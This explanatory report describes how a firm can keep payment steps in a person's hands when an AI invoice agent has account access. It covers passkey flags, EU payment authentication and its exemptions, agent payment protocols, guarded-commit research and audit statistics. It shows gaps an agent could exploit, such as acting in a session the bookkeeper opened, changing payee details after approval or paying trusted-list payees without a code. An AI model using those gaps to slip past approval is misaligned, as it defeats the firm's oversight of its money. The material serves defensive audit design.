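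WebAuthn, the login standard behind passkeys, provides one way to enforce a reservation. *Web Authentication* (World Wide Web Consortium, 2026) describes how it works. An authenticator, such as a phone or a USB key, holds a private key that the website's code cannot access. The website sends a random challenge, the user touches the authenticator or gives it a fingerprint or PIN, and the authenticator signs the challenge. The website checks the signature against the public key it stored when the user registered.

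The signed data includes two flags. The user-presence flag shows that somebody completed a simple test, usually a touch, so it can't distinguish the bookkeeper from a colleague at her desk. The user-verification flag shows that the authenticator also checked a PIN, a password or a physical trait such as a fingerprint. A website can require, prefer or discourage verification, and a login without it fails only if the website requires it. An auditor should check which setting the bank uses.

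Even the verification flag doesn't identify a particular person. Two colleagues may know the same PIN, or both may have enrolled their fingerprints on one laptop. W3C also notes that an authenticator can be part of the browser's software, and its flags may then be no more trustworthy than the browser. An agent that controls the whole computer might be able to operate such an authenticator, but it can't physically touch a USB key.

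The flags cover only the moment of signing. If the bookkeeper logs in with her fingerprint and the agent then works in the open session, the bank has good evidence that she logged in but none about who pressed "pay". To get that evidence, the bank has to ask for a new signature when the payment is made.

### Tying the act to one payment

European law goes further and ties the proof to a particular payment. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) sets the rules for "strong customer authentication", which requires the bank to check at least two of three things: something the payer knows, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. The check produces a code that works only once. For a remote payment, the bank must also tell the payer the amount and the payee, and the code must be specific to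 both. If an agent later changes either, the code becomes invalid.

The regulation leaves the technical method open, and the European Banking Authority (EBA) has confirmed that the code need not come from the payer's own device. An auditor therefore has to find out which method each bank uses, and in particular whether the payer sees the details on a screen the agent can't alter.

For a batch of payments, the code has to match the total and the list of payees. Under that wording, the code would still be valid if an agent swapped the amounts owed to two suppliers.

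Banks may also skip strong authentication for some payments. The exemptions cover payments to payees on a trusted list the payer has created, repeats of a fixed payment, remote payments of up to €30 within certain running limits, payments through some corporate systems, and payments the bank scores as low-risk. If the printer is on the trusted list, the bank may let an agent with access to the account pay it without a code. Adding a payee to the list does require authentication, so the list works much like pre-approval. A firm that relies on its bank to stop the agent needs to know which exemptions the bank uses.

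Osborne Clarke's *Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's briefing, confirms that these rules apply to payments started by agents, which have no special regime. According to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026), the Council of the EU adopted its position on a new Payment Services Regulation on 29 October 2026, but Parliament still has to vote. HSF Kramer, another law firm, says the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, which means autumn 2028 at the earliest.

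Protocols for shopping agents use signed documents instead of a code. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the agent assembles one authorisation for the purchase and another for the payment. It sends both to a "trusted surface", a display that obtains the user's consent and is not allowed to use a language model. If the user is present, she sees the final basket and price and signs for exactly that purchase. If she will be absent, she signs a set of limits beforehand, and the agent later signs the final purchase with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies then use ordinary software to check the purchase against her limits.

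The signatures let an auditor distinguish a purchase that the user saw from one that merely fell within her limits. But the agent submits the documents and completes the purchase in both modes, so AP2 provides approval and pre-approval without handing the purchase back to the user. The specification comes closest to handing back in a remark that a traditional checkout can often replace the signed documents when the user is present.

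An auditor should also ask how the merchant confirmed the user's signature. AP2 allows the merchant to use either the user's own credential or a list of trusted agent providers. The list is weaker evidence because the merchant has to trust the provider to have reported the user's consent correctly.

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) strengthens the record by requiring the purchase authorisation to contain the full checkout, including the merchant's signature. In a dispute, the authorisations and receipts together can show what each party agreed to. The details may change because working groups of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, are still standardising AP2.

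### Binding a decision to the action it covers

Bindschaedler and colleagues designed guarded commits for actions that are hard to reverse, such as merging new code into a live product. They observe that before agents, the person who approved a merge typically also held the credential used to carry it out, which tied the approval to the action. When an agent holds the credential and a person reviews the change somewhere else, that link is lost, and a log entry reading "Alice approved" doesn't show which version she approved.

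Their remedy is to give the credential to a small program, the commit adapter, instead of the agent. The adapter carries out the action only if it finds a record of the decision that meets four conditions:

- The agent's path to the action passed through the required approval.
- The decision came under the same version of the policy, and the same earlier records, that applied when the task began.
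- The item about to go out is exactly the one the decision covered.
- Any reuse of an earlier decision, or any automatic approval, meets the policy's conditions.

Suppose the bookkeeper approves a payment of £1,840 to the printer and the agent then changes the account number. The payment no longer matches the record, so the adapter blocks it. The adapter would also block the payment if the agent had reached that step without her approval.

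The researchers first tested the checker, the part that checks whether a plan contains the right approvals. They generated 999 artificial plans, some with an approval that was missing, of the wrong kind, or covering only some routes. The checker made no mistakes, but the researchers had written both the plans and the faults.

They then reconstructed records from 271,035 past cases of people reviewing code, translations and writing suggestions. The stored item matched its original digital fingerprint in all 252,386 cases where they compared the two. They also estimated how many reviews a firm could skip by reusing earlier decisions on identical material and adding rules for supposedly safe cases.

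| Type of work | Reviews skipped by reuse alone | Reviews skipped by reuse and rules | Skipped reviews where the person had decided differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 0.9% | 8.5% | About 1% |
| Translations | 16.8% | 25.0% | About 42% |
| Writing suggestions | 72.0% | 72.0% (no rule added) | About 38% |

The translation rule let short, apparently low-risk passages through without review. In roughly 63% of the extra cases it skipped, its result differed from the person's recorded decision. Some of these differences may have been matters of taste, but the rule was clearly much looser than intended. The ledger did show that this rule was the source of the problem. A firm could test its own exemptions, such as a list of trusted suppliers, against past decisions in the same way.

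The experiments provide little evidence about how well the design resists a determined agent. They didn't use a live system or test whether an agent could reach the adapter's credential. The public records also contained no proof of who the reviewers were.

A guarded commit is still a form of approval, because the adapter performs the action. For a reserved step, the firm can keep the same record but leave the credential with the bookkeeper, so that the same person again decides and acts. The bank's authentication code can then replace part of the adapter's function by ensuring that the amount and payee don't change after she agrees to them.

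### Acting without understanding

A forged invoice can pass all these checks. The bookkeeper approves the payment with her fingerprint, and the bank issues a code for the amount and payee shown on her screen. Every record is valid even though the money went to a criminal.

W3C defines user consent as including reading and understanding the prompt, but an authenticator can detect only the gesture. Bindschaedler and colleagues also say that a valid record doesn't establish that the decision was correct. Criminals already exploit this weakness, and Osborne Clarke cites European reports that fraudsters increasingly manipulate people into starting payments themselves instead of attacking the authentication. People can also perform a step without thinking, just as they can approve one without thinking, so an auditor who wants to know whether the bookkeeper notices mistakes has to test her as well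 as the agent.

### Testing the agent

The auditor first lists the reserved steps and every route to each one. For the invoice agent, the list should include the payment button, scheduled payments, standing orders, uploaded payment files and changes to the trusted list. She then builds test cases that reach these steps in a copy of the bank's website that moves no money.

The cases should include the situations most likely to cause a mistake:

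- a payment button with an unfamiliar label,
- a user who writes "get this paid today",
- a note from another agent claiming that somebody has approved the payment,
- a script that pays as one of its many actions, and
- a bookkeeper who doesn't answer.

Each case that reaches a reserved step needs a near-identical case in which the agent should carry on, as in Liu and colleagues' tests. For example, the second case might have a button that only saves a draft. The auditor uses the copy's own records, not the agent's reports, to count how often the agent fails to hand back a reserved step and how often it stops when it should carry on.

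If an agent stops at each reserved step with probability $r$ and its misses are independent, its chance of missing at least one of $k$ steps is

$$1-r^k$$

OpenAI reported a recall of 92% for Operator's confirmations. At that rate, if misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss in ten steps that need confirmation is about 57%. Keeping that chance below 5% requires a recall of about 99.5%. If a single flaw causes all the misses, the chance of any miss falls towards 8%, but when the flaw occurs, the agent misses all ten steps.

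To see how much a clean test result proves, let $p$ be the true miss rate. The chance of seeing no misses in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Independent tests | Misses | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
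|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | About 10% |
| 100 | 0 | About 3% |
| 300 | 0 | About 1% |
| 300 | 1 | About 1.6% |
| 600 | 0 | About 0.5% |

An auditor who wants evidence of 99.5% recall needs about 600 tests without a miss. The tests should cover different pages, because running the same page 600 times shows only how the agent handles that page.

She should also test the safeguards separately. She can measure how often the model stops without the software check by switching the check off, then test the check by turning it back on and instructing the agent to pay. If the model misses 8% of reserved steps and the check lets through 5% of wrongful attempts, 0.4% of reserved steps go wrong, provided the two fail independently. But both may well miss a reserved step behind a button labelled "continue", so she needs to test the whole system too.

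### Testing the person

In the second part of the audit, the auditor plants errors in the agent's preparation and counts how many the bookkeeper catches. The auditor might change a digit in the account number, add a zero, resubmit an invoice the firm has already paid, or forge one. The wrong account should belong to the firm, so a missed error costs nothing. The bookkeeper should know that such tests happen, but not when.

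Planted errors have to be rare, or the reviewer will look harder than usual. This makes the test slow, because at one planted error in every 50 payments, a firm that pays 40 invoices a week needs almost a year to plant 40 errors. If she catches 30 of them, her observed catch rate is 75%, but her true rate could plausibly be from 60% to 86%. The auditor should also report forgeries separately from obvious slips.

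The two parts of the audit can then go into one estimate. As before, $p_A$ is the agent's error rate and $d'$ is the share of its errors that the bookkeeper catches when she makes the payment. If the agent's recall is $r$, and leaving aside her own slips, the share of payments that go wrong is

$$p_A(1-r\,d')$$

With an error rate of 2%, a recall of 92% and a catch rate of 75%, 0.62% of payments go wrong. Withholding the credential, so that the agent can never pay, lowers this only to 0.5%. Raising her catch rate to 90%, with recall still at 92%, lowers it to about 0.34%. In this example, giving her better documents and more time prevents more wrong payments than perfect enforcement does.

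The same method could help settle whether performing a step makes people more attentive than approving it. The auditor would randomly assign planted errors to payments the bookkeeper makes or to payments she only approves. Reliably detecting a 20-point difference in the share of errors she catches, such as 75% against 55%, would take about 85 errors in each group. Detecting a five-point difference would take over 1,200. Few firms could run this test alone, but a bank or an agent's vendor could run it across many customers.

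EU payment law is one model for who should do the auditing. It requires banks to have operationally independent specialists test and audit their authentication measures. Banks that skip authentication for low-risk payments need an audit every year, with an external auditor in the first year and at least every three years after that.

### A log for the printer's invoice

Between audits, the firm needs a log that shows who carried out each step. Part of it might look like this:

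| Time | Step | Reserved | Executed by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | Fill in the form for £1,840 | No | Agent | Browser's action record |
| 14:03 | Stop and hand back the payment | No | Agent | Rule and its version, copies of the invoice and order |
| 14:20 | Open the invoice and order | No | Bookkeeper | Document viewer's record |
| 14:26 | Submit the payment | Yes | Bookkeeper | Bank's confirmation of amount, payee and user verification |
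| 14:27 | File the record | No | Agent | Copy in the firm's archive |

The log entry for the payment should rely on the bank's evidence, because clicks in a shared browser don't show who made them and the agent's own report may be wrong. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the log. The six minutes between opening the documents and paying don't prove that the bookkeeper read them, but a gap of two seconds would strongly suggest that she didn't.

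The log should also record attempts that the software blocked, payments the bookkeeper refused, and whether each takeover began because the agent stopped or because she stepped in. Without the blocked attempts, an auditor can't tell an agent that keeps trying to pay from one that always stops. AWS recommends recording who reviewed a request, when the request and the answer arrived, what the reviewer decided, and whether the request passed to somebody else. Osborne Clarke adds the limits on the agent's authority and whether the payment triggered further authentication.

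Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems can automatically record events throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor the systems in use. Organisations that use such systems generally have to keep the logs for at least six months. The record-keeping duty is separate from the human oversight that Article 14 requires. An ordinary invoice agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act.

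Article 12 doesn't generally require logs to record whether a person or the system carried out each step. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified a match. A recruitment agent would probably be high-risk, but its log could meet the article's wording without recording whether the agent or a recruiter sent each rejection. A firm that reserves rejections for recruiters has to add this information itself.
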